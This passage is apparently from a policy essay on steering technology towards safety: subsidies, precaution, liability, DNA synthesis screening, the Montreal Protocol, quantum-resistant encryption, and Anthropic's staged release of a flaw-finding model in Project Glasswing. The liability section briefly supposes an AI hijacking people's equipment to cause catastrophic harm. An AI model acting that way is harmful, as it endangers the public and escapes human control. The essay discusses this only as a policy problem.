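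The lock-in that makes a temporary subsidy's effects permanent may also be weak in AI. It depends on researchers in clean and dirty technologies building on separate bodies of knowledge, and Dechezleprêtre and Hémous note that it can disappear if each field learns enough from the other. AI safety researchers often study the same models and use the same methods as colleagues who make AI more powerful. By Myers's measure, that should make it fairly cheap to move people into safety research, but a company could hire them back just as cheaply.

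The model fits better where a substitute technology has paying customers. Drug companies, for example, might pay for mirror proteins made by chemical synthesis. If governments subsidised better chemical methods now, those methods might get far enough ahead that nobody would have a commercial reason to make the proteins with mirror ribosomes or bacteria. The model also suggests doing this early, before companies have invested in the biological method.

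### Is the market choosing the wrong kind of AI?

Daron Acemoglu, who helped write the climate model, has applied similar reasoning to AI and jobs. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019), he and Pascual Restrepo argue that companies put too much effort into automating existing work and too little into creating new tasks for people. An AI system could replace a teacher, for instance, or help the teacher see what each pupil is struggling with. They think the emphasis on automation has held down wages and increased inequality without raising productivity much.

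Acemoglu and Restrepo give several reasons why the market might get this wrong. American tax rules favour machines. In later work with Andrea Manera, they estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5% after a 2017 reform. Employers also often pay more than the lowest wage a worker would accept, so they can gain from automation even when society doesn't. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 but could produce only $40,000 worth elsewhere, and a machine does the job for $45,000. The employer saves $5,000 by buying the machine, but society uses $45,000 of resources to free a worker who now produces $40,000. They add that many leading AI researchers see matching human abilities as the natural goal of their field, which influences what younger researchers work on.

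The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb object in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating one person's work often creates opportunities for others. London taxi drivers used to spend years memorising the city's streets. Navigation software automated that skill, which hurt those drivers but let many other people earn money by driving. Discouraging the software because it replaced human expertise would have protected a small group at the expense of a larger, less skilled one. The economists doubt that knowing whether an inventor intended to automate or to assist helps much in predicting who will benefit.

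This is a good reason not to let officials sort AI projects into helpful and harmful ones, but a weaker reason to keep the tax rules, which favour machines whether or not they help workers. A government could tax labour and software more equally without predicting what any particular invention will do.

### Who should choose the direction?

A single foundation can hasten a protective technology, so a few wealthy donors and their advisers can influence what technology everyone else lives with. Even an elected government that subsidises research usually relies on experts, many of whom have a professional interest in which research gets funded.

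Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, argues for making such choices openly and democratically. In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016), he defends the precautionary principle, which the world's governments endorsed at a summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment from threats of serious or irreversible damage. Critics often say that this stifles invention, but Stirling replies that precaution is "about steering innovation, not blocking it", because technology can develop along many branches and doubts about one branch help the others.

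Stirling would have regulators compare a technology with its alternatives, including doing nothing, and examine its claimed benefits as closely as its risks. He thinks ordinary risk assessment often hides political choices. Experts have to decide which harms to count and how to weigh them, and reasonable assumptions can lead to very different results. Established industries are in the best position to get regulators to adopt their assumptions, and can then present those assumptions as neutral science.

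*Responsibility and the hidden politics of directionality* (2024) distinguishes pushing a technology harder towards a goal already set from letting people choose among several goals. It criticises governments for describing innovation as a race along a single track, which makes anyone who questions the route look like an opponent of science. People who hasten protective technologies are open to part of this criticism. Hardly anyone objects to preventing a pandemic, but the methods range from better ventilation to monitoring what people buy and whom they meet, and those affected may have strong preferences among them.

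Democratic choice has its own difficulties in this field. Future generations have the most to lose from a permanent catastrophe but can't vote. Some debates would require publishing details that could help an attacker. Public discussion also takes time, which may be short if AI speeds up research. These problems are less serious for broad decisions, such as how much surveillance to accept for safety, than for choosing between two vaccine designs. A legislature could make the broad decisions and leave the designs to specialists.

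Nielsen has a related worry about differential technology development as a whole. He says it assumes that "the cure for technology is more technology", and so gives more power to people who understand and build technology, even when an invention helps attackers and defenders equally. He notices that people who want to speed up AI and people who fear it will kill everyone both feel able to influence technology, whereas for many other people it is "something done to them". He supports the strategy anyway, but wants societies to pursue it without giving up liberal values. Treaties and laws can sometimes provide protection without new inventions, but they also shift power to the officials who enforce them.

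## How can incentives be set against harmful uses?

The market pressure that made jets safer after the Comet crashes is an example of what Nielsen calls a "safety loop". People notice a harm and change what they buy, so companies change what they make. The loop is so strong in aviation that a fault on a Boeing aircraft gets wide coverage even if nobody dies. Nielsen thinks carmakers face little scrutiny by comparison, although cars are much more dangerous.

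With refrigerators, the loop worked for ammonia but failed for CFCs. Manufacturers gave up ammonia because leaks threatened their own customers, but the damage that CFCs did to the ozone layer fell on the whole world. This damage was an externality, here a harm instead of a benefit. Suppose a can of hairspray is worth $1 to its buyer and does $3 of damage, spread over eight billion people. The world would be better off without it, but the buyer's own share of the damage is far less than a cent.

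Nielsen considers "externality" too simple a name for what goes wrong, since the loop can also fail when a product slowly harms the people who use it. Asbestos injured many workers who handled it, but their cancers took decades to appear.

A government can try to correct incentives with a tax. If each tonne of a pollutant does $50 of damage and is taxed at $50, a factory will prevent every tonne it can for less than $50. Officials don't have to know how the factory will do this, but they do have to measure the pollution and estimate the damage. Catastrophic risks are hard to tax because both the risk and the damage are hard to quantify. Nielsen suggests that taxes on risky technology could pay for a fund that invests in protective technology, as some people have proposed using carbon taxes to pay for carbon removal. Unlike research subsidies from general taxation, this would charge the people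 who create the danger.

### What a scandal did to medical scanners

Bad publicity can sometimes restore the incentive to prevent harm without a new law. In October 2009, the Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had used the wrong settings on a CT scanner, a machine that combines many X-rays into a detailed picture. Over the next two years, the New York Times published more than 20 articles about the risks of medical radiation.

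Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, studied how manufacturers responded. They compared eight categories of American patents for safety features, such as shielding patients or controlling the dose, with 132 categories for other features of the same kinds of device. From 2010, companies applied for about 3.4 patents a year in each safety category, about 110% more than the 1.6 or so that the comparison suggested they would otherwise have applied for.

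This estimate may be too high, because companies could have moved engineers to safety from other features, which would reduce patenting in the comparison group. When Galasso and Luo compared the safety patents with patents for medical implants or for devices that don't use radiation, the increase was between 56% and 87%. It was still 36% in the strictest test, which left out every company that patented in both groups. Applications to sell new radiation devices also rose by about 30%.

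Some of the inventions were simple, such as an alert when the dose is too high. Others used an old method of constructing images, which manufacturers had shelved for years. It was slower and gave worse images, but it could reduce the dose much further than adjusting the usual method could. Doctors ordered fewer high-radiation scans, and hospitals became more likely to replace their CT scanners.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the manufacturers hadn't broken its rules, and Congress never passed a proposed law on certifying scanner operators. But the FDA began taking longer to approve radiation devices, so companies may have been responding to the regulator as well as to customers. The increase in patenting became statistically clear only in 2013, about three years after the coverage peaked.

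A scare can also hold back safety research. According to the same research, reported in The Varsity, a University of Toronto student newspaper, Japan's government stopped supporting nuclear technology after the Fukushima accident, and this restricted work on making the country's reactors safer.

### When lawsuits help and when they hurt

Courts can make a company pay for harm even if its customers don't react. Two earlier studies found that this liability encourages invention on average, although people often say it does the opposite. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs spent more of their revenue on research. Doctors who might be sued also have more reason to want safer equipment, and Galasso and Luo later found that companies patented fewer medical devices after American states limited doctors' liability for malpractice.

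In another paper, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), Galasso and Luo describe a case where liability did a lot of damage. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients sued DuPont instead, because it had supplied the polymer and had plenty of money. Implants were a tiny part of the business for DuPont and similar suppliers, so many of them stopped selling to implant makers, including those whose products had no faults. Patenting of other implants fell by 36% compared with other medical devices. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four or five years later.

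Galasso and Luo think something similar could happen in AI and robotics, where a few large suppliers serve many start-ups that couldn't pay for a serious accident. Their more recent *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* finds a narrower effect. After lawsuits over one kind of medical device, companies introduce fewer new products of that kind, but their patent applications and new products of other kinds don't fall. Whether this decline is good depends on whether the products that weren't introduced would have been dangerous.

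#### Companies that can't pay

Vitek's bankruptcy also shows why liability gives small companies too little reason to be careful. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage, and could halve that chance by spending $5 million a year. The precaution would prevent an average of $50 million of damage a year. But the company can't lose more than the $1 billion it has, so the precaution would save it an average of only $500,000 a year, and it won't spend the $5 million.

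Compulsory insurance can change this. If the company has to carry $20 billion of cover, the precaution reduces the insurer's average yearly payout by $10 million. An insurer that can check whether the company has taken the precaution could offer a discount larger than the precaution's $5 million cost. If the insurer can't check, the company may become even less careful, because the insurer now pays for the damage.

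American nuclear power stations must carry liability insurance. Each operator buys its own cover, and all the operators must contribute if an accident costs more than that cover, so they have a reason to care how the others run their reactors. The individual cover and shared contributions together provide about $16 billion. But the law also limits the operators' liability to roughly that amount, and the Fukushima accident has cost Japan well over $100 billion. Insurance is also hard to price for a kind of disaster that has never happened, because insurers base their prices on past claims.

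### Who should pay when an AI causes harm?

*d/acc* (Vitalik Buterin, 2025) proposes using liability to make AI safer, partly because detailed rules soon go out of date. For example, SB-1047, a proposed Californian law, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million.

Buterin would start by making users liable, because they decide what to do with an AI system. If they had to pay for the harm it did, they would want systems that follow instructions closely, and companies would have less reason to build ones that act on their own. Making developers liable instead would give them more reason to spy on their customers or keep their models secret.

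The usual objection to holding users liable is that many are anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company is neither, so the company would still have to build products that its wealthier customers could use without fear of being sued. He accepts that this isn't a complete answer, and would also hold developers and deployers (companies that offer AI as a service) liable. Deployer liability would do little about a model that anyone can download and run, but Buterin expected the most powerful models to be closed.

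His most unusual proposal is to hold people liable if an AI takes over their equipment, for example by hacking it, and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. Laboratories, data centres and many other organisations would then have a strong reason to improve their security, whether or not they used AI themselves. But DuPont's response to the implant lawsuits suggests that a cloud computing company that feared enormous claims might refuse to serve small customers, including those developing defences. Courts might reduce that danger by holding owners liable only if they had neglected reasonable precautions, though this would also weaken the incentive to find new ones.

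#### Damages that nobody can collect

After a catastrophe that killed most people, there might be no court to award damages and nobody to receive them. Even if society survived, a company could lose no more than everything it had, so the threat of a lawsuit can't make it treat a global catastrophe as worse than bankruptcy. Buterin's point about wealthier customers doesn't solve this problem, because they couldn't pay for the damage either.

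The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that when a company causes a small accident, courts could also charge it for the catastrophe it risked. Suppose a type of failure usually does $10 million of damage, but one time in a thousand does $10 trillion. The average damage is then about $10 billion, so a court that awarded only $10 million after an ordinary failure would leave out 99.9% of it. Awarding the full $10 billion would give companies the right incentive to prevent such failures, if they had enough money or insurance to pay.

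Weil's approach requires small failures to come before the large one, and courts to estimate how bad things might have been. Buterin's rule about hijacked equipment could help a little more, because the precautions that stop ordinary hackers would also make a catastrophic attack harder. But he thinks militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe from superintelligence, and liability wouldn't apply to them.

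### Checking who buys synthetic DNA

A tax or a lawsuit won't deter a terrorist who wants to start a pandemic, but the terrorist might need to buy supplies from people it would deter. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by checking whether the sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that in 2006 somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier without adequate checks. Some companies began screening voluntarily soon afterwards.

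If a company screens orders of synthetic DNA or RNA, it may lose customers to rivals with weaker checks. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) explains that screening can raise a supplier's costs and slow its deliveries, while the benefit goes to society as a whole. RAND assumes that checking the customer behind each flagged order costs €100, though some companies report costs nearer $20.

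A few careless suppliers can undo much of the protection that screening provides. Suppose an attacker tries three suppliers at random and any supplier that screens will refuse the order. If 80% of suppliers screen, the attacker has about a 49% chance of finding one that doesn't. If 99% screen, the chance is about 3%. The few that don't screen matter even more if the attacker already knows which they are.

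RAND compared three policies for the EU over ten years and estimated average annual net benefits of €193 million from voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion from making screening a condition of EU research funding, and €4.6 billion from a law covering everyone. The ranking is more believable than the amounts, because the figures depend on guesses about how often rare disasters happen.

By late 2026, the United States, Britain and the EU were each using or considering a different one of these approaches.

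| | Rule | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding, and up to five years without access to more |
| United Kingdom | Guidance issued in October 2024 | Nobody | None |
| European Union | Law proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | All suppliers, once the law applies | Up to 5% of worldwide yearly revenue |

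Under the American policy, federally funded scientists can buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. They must not run a job unless approved screening software has authorised it. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so the university has reason to watch what its staff buy.

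The British guidance also asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and have customers update their information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a legal duty to screen.

#### What remains voluntary

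The American policy doesn't cover purchases by laboratories that receive no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that such laboratories do about 25% of the country's research on human pathogens. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang, 2026) reports other criticisms. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules apply only to new synthesizers, and that manufacturers don't have to buy back the many machines already in use. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that an attacker could avoid screening by dividing an order among several suppliers. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the policy real progress but doubts that the agency in charge of the standards will get enough money to enforce them.

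There is an international standard for screening, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that countries don't have to adopt it. Mehta and Hopkins say that China and India have no national policy, although the large Chinese supplier BGI says it screens its orders. They expect American rules to have some influence abroad, because American buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases and foreign suppliers want to keep their business.

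Many suppliers would like the law to go further. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A Senate bill would have the Department of Commerce require all gene synthesis providers to screen, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, argues that a law would stop careful companies from being undercut and make screening cheaper through economies of scale. Large suppliers may also support a law because they can comply more easily than small ones. Mehta and Hopkins think public standards and a competitive market in screening services would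 help smaller companies keep up.

### The Montreal Protocol

A country that regulates alone has much the same problem as a careful DNA supplier, because production can move abroad. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is probably the best example of governments solving this problem.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland discovered in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Almost nothing breaks CFCs down in the lower atmosphere, so they eventually drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

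DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, called the theory that they damaged the ozone layer unproven, but promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays anyway. Companies already had cheap alternatives, such as pumps and other propellants, and the United States banned CFCs from most aerosols in 1978. Replacing them in refrigerators and insulating foam was harder. DuPont worked on substitutes in the late 1970s but cut back around 1980, when further regulation began to look unlikely. The substitutes would have cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would have chosen them.

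In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone over part of Antarctica had fallen by more than a third in spring. By 1986, American manufacturers had stopped opposing an international limit because they expected stricter rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. The American government also had a strong interest in acting. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's limits would cost the country $21 billion but bring about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country joined, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.

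Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established what was causing the ozone losses over Antarctica. Industrial countries promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and developing countries got ten extra years. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Members couldn't buy CFCs from those countries, and later they also couldn't sell CFCs to them or import their products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Staying out therefore became more expensive as more countries joined. In 1990, members added a fund to help developing countries pay for the switch away from CFCs, and China and India joined soon afterwards.

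By 1988, new measurements had linked the Antarctic ozone losses to chlorine, and DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. Governments then turned the limits into a nearly complete ban, which took effect in industrial countries in 1996 and in developing ones in 2010.

#### What the incentives did and what the ban did

Consumer choice and cheap substitutes greatly reduced the use of CFCs in American aerosols before there was a treaty. They did much less to reduce it in refrigerators, because the substitutes cost more. Legal limits mattered most there, because they guaranteed customers for a company that built a factory to make substitutes.

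The United States also used prices to make the cuts cheaper. It let companies trade permits to produce CFCs, and from 1990 it taxed the most common ones at $1.37 a pound, more than their usual price. Companies that could easily give up CFCs had a reason to do so early, which left the remaining supply for those that couldn't. The trade restrictions made it costly for governments to stay out of the treaty, and the fund made it affordable to join.

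Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the Montreal Protocol originally covered. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. But after 2012, emissions of one banned CFC rose, and scientists traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the cheating became public. Many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

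An ozone treaty can survive a few years of cheating because the damage builds up slowly and depends on the total amount released. It also helped that a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, that scientists could detect violations by sampling the air, and that no country's military strength depended on the chemicals. A treaty on engineered viruses or powerful AI would have few of these advantages.

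### Does protection make people careless?

Protection can worsen incentives if people take more risks when they feel safer, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety features that the United States had required in new cars since the 1960s. He compared road deaths with the number expected from earlier trends and concluded that the rules hadn't reduced the total. He argued that the rules had saved people inside cars, but that drivers had become more reckless and killed more pedestrians.

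Suppose 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians die on a country's roads each year. Seat belts halve the chance that a crash kills someone in a car, but drivers become careless and have 20% more crashes. Deaths in cars fall to 48 and pedestrian deaths rise to 24, so the total falls from 100 to 72. Crashes would have to rise by about 67% to cancel the fall in total deaths. But even a small rise in crashes harms pedestrians, because seat belts don't protect them.

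Later research has mostly found that the safety benefit remains. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states that introduced seat belt laws at different times. They found that belts saved fewer lives than the government had assumed, but found no significant evidence that people who wore them drove more carelessly. American road deaths per mile have also fallen by about 80% since 1966, though better roads and medical care contributed.

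Drivers in NASCAR, an American racing series, seem to have driven more recklessly as their cars became safer (Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit, 2007). Taking a corner faster might win a racing driver the race, but it gains an ordinary driver little. This kind of risk compensation is therefore a bigger worry when companies or countries compete, since they may use better protection to move faster instead of to be safer.

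Critics have the same worry about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance with tiny particles in the stratosphere. They fear that governments and oil companies would use it as an excuse not to cut emissions. In an experiment in Germany, Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) told some participants about the technique and then let all of them buy carbon offsets. Those who had learned about it bought more, perhaps because hearing about it made climate change seem more serious.

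That is reassuring about individuals but may not apply to governments and oil companies, which have much more to gain from delay. Nobody has used solar geoengineering on a large scale, so we have no record of how they would respond. Carelessness could also do more harm than it does on the roads. If emissions kept rising while the particles hid their effect, and a war or political dispute then stopped the programme, much of the hidden warming could arrive within a decade or two. Some scholars have suggested giving countries a say in any such programme only if they cut their emissions, so that the prospect of geoengineering would give them a reason to make those cuts.

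## Does it work to give defenders a head start?

A DNA supplier can often tell a dangerous order from a harmless one, because few people have a good reason to buy smallpox genes. It is much harder to tell dangerous from harmless uses of a tool that finds software flaws, because engineers who want to fix a flaw and thieves who want to break in through it both have to find it. But the tool's maker can still decide who gets it first.

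Staged access means releasing a technology to defenders first and to others later. The software industry has long done something similar with individual security flaws. People who find a flaw normally tell the developers privately and wait about 90 days before publishing the details, to give them time to fix it.

A head start only helps if defenders use it before attackers catch up. Suppose defenders get a tool eight months before attackers do. They need one month to find the flaws in a program, three to write repairs, and six for most users to install them. This takes ten months in total, so attackers have two months to exploit flaws that defenders already know about. Defenders would still finish a month late if a better tool found the flaws instantly, but they would finish a month early if users installed the repairs twice as fast.

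### Encryption that resists quantum computers

Cryptographers have had an unusually long head start against quantum computers. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer break the encryption that protected most private communication online. Nobody has yet built one that large. The engineering has been slow enough to give defenders decades to prepare without anyone having to restrict access to the machines.

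They didn't use all of that time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for replacement methods only in 2016. Cryptographers then spent years trying to break each other's proposals. One candidate, SIKE, survived until 2022, when two researchers broke it with an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's discovery.

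Web browsers have adopted the new encryption quickly. Cloudflare, which carries about a fifth of the world's web traffic, turned on an early version by default in October 2022. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), the new encryption protected most human traffic on its network by late October 2025. heise online's *Cloudflare Report* attributes the rapid growth to browser updates. Most people didn't have to do anything or even know about the change. By March 2026 the share was above 60%, according to Cyber Impact, a website that cites Cloudflare's data.

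Those figures don't cover authentication, which lets a computer check that a website or software update is genuine. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that Cloudflare considered authentication harder to replace than encryption, because it depends on long-lived keys and on other companies' systems. Organisations also have to switch off the old methods, since an attacker might otherwise trick a computer into using them.

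#### Why data stolen now shortens the lead

An attacker can copy encrypted data today and keep it until a quantum computer can read it. Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for ten years, the hospital needs five years to change its encryption, and a large enough quantum computer arrives in twelve. The hospital finishes seven years before the computer arrives, but a thief who copies a new record in year four can read it in year twelve, two years before it stops being sensitive. To protect every record, the hospital would have to finish by year two.

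The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple rule. If data must stay secret for x years, the change takes y years and the machine arrives in z years, some secrets are at risk whenever x + y is greater than z. Authentication, by contrast, only has to be ready when the machine arrives, because nobody can impersonate a bank retroactively. But some equipment stays in use for so long that its makers need to start early.

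Nobody knows z, and recent estimates of it have shortened. In April 2026, Cloudflare set itself a deadline of 2029 for full protection, citing advances in quantum hardware and software. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) brought the deadline forward to 2027 because AI had sped up research. An American executive order sets a deadline of 2030, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*.

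The new encryption could also turn out to be weaker than people think. Much of it is secure only if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, are hard to solve. Anthropic recently published new mathematics on these problems. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) explains that the resulting attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Many systems combine a new method with an old one, so that an attacker would have to break both.

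### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had much less time when it decided to stage access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company couldn't leave that skill out, because it came from the model's general ability to understand and modify code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the plan, which began on 7 April 2026, as giving defenders "a head start". Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access to the model, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

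Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Outsiders can't check that figure, because the partners kept most of the details private while they made repairs. More is known about open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, because Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published the number of flaws at each stage.

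| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
| High or critical flaws reported to the projects | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The last two rows are not simply a subset of the rows above, because about 175 of the 530 reports went to projects that had asked to receive them before anyone checked them. People had confirmed another 827 serious flaws that Anthropic hadn't yet reported.

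#### Why repair became the bottleneck

The model could find suspected flaws much faster than people could deal with them. For each one, Anthropic or an outside security firm had to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it was, check that nobody had already fixed it, and write a report. The project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, then had to design a repair, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

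If maintainers can repair ten flaws a month but receive thirty reports, their backlog grows by twenty a month. A better tool for finding flaws makes the backlog grow faster without speeding up repairs. It can slow repairs if maintainers have to spend time rejecting false reports. A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so people who don't install it may be in more danger than before.

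The results were much better for Firefox. Anthropic reports that Mozilla, the browser's developer, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code and can change it themselves, and the browser normally updates itself. But the 271 includes only flaws that Mozilla both found and fixed, so we can't tell from it how many others remained.

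Other companies also repaired their own code quickly. In three weeks, customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This suggests that the low count in open-source projects depended more on who was responsible for the repairs than on the flaws themselves.

#### Criticism of the project

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He was glad that it had found so many, but pointed out that almost none had been patched. He thought something about the data was "fishy" and objected to Anthropic asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

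Anthropic had already given three reasons for the low patch count: much of the 90-day period for patches remained, some projects had probably patched without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first two imply that the count would rise with time, but the overload could get worse as more reports arrived.

Anthropic's disclosure ledger partly addresses the complaint about trust. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint of the details. When it later reveals the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. This stops Anthropic from rewriting its findings unnoticed, but outsiders can't check that a flaw is real until the details are out.

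One of Schneier's readers replied that, without the missing data, Schneier couldn't know whether Mythos was better than its rivals either. Tests by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, give some support to Anthropic. By May, Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. But these tests measure skill at attacking whole networks, which isn't quite the same as skill at finding flaws in code, and ten attempts are too few to measure the difference between the models precisely.

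#### Who gets protected

Another objection is that a private company chose who would be protected first. Organisations outside the project will face the same attackers as those inside it, but with less time to prepare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that power, water and healthcare were among the industries not well represented in the first group. In June, the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people, a standard that a local hospital or a small country's tax office could hardly meet.

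The choice matters less when a partner makes software that many others use. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a small hospital can install the repair without having access to the model. But that doesn't help with software written just for the hospital, or with a machine whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools.

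Giving more defenders access increases the risk that one of them will leak or misuse the tool. Suppose each organisation independently has a 0.5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is then about 22% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 200. Anthropic requires new partners to meet security standards, which should lower the risk from each one, but those standards may also exclude the small organisations that most need help.

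Governments could make the choice instead, and would be more accountable to the people left out, at least in their own countries. But they might also favour their own countries' companies or keep some flaws secret to use for spying. The American government at one point issued an export control directive to suspend all access to a later model, Mythos 5, and its sister model, Fable 5. Later versions of both were available by October.

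### What happened by December

The number of repairs rose between May and November, but the number of reports rose by more. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May totals for flaws of every severity, and Anthropic (2026) published new totals in November.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
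| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Projects patched 532 flaws between the two dates, or nearly 100 a month. At that pace, they would need almost four years to deal with the other 4,458 reports, even if no more arrived. It should take less time than that, because many of the reports went out unchecked and some will turn out to be wrong. Anthropic still says human checking is the step that limits how much it can report.

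The security company VulnCheck was more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the total of 629 includes every repair that a project has released, whether or not its maintainers replied to Anthropic. The larger number is therefore the better measure of repairs, though neither measures how many users have installed them.

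VulnCheck also noticed that entries marked as duplicates had grown from 2 to about 1,670 in two months. It took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while the reports waited, but in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the label means that Anthropic had listed the same flaw twice. The worry is still reasonable, because Anthropic has confirmed flaws that it hasn't had time to report, and an attacker could find one of them independently.

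VulnCheck's evidence about report quality is stronger. Of 34 published reports on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers said 19 weren't security flaws, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of checked findings are real, because outside firms had checked only about 17% of the total. KIberblick also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Exaggeration matters because overworked maintainers use the ratings to decide what to repair first.

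The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that partners in the private part of the project verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. That is more than 20 times the roughly 5,500 that Anthropic had verified through open-source scanning by October. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and it counts flaws found, not flaws repaired.

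#### Wider access

Anthropic widened access in stages. In August, it began letting business customers see what Mythos 5 found when it scanned their code, without using the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This gives defenders much of the benefit with less risk of misuse, though an attacker could still try to submit someone else's code.

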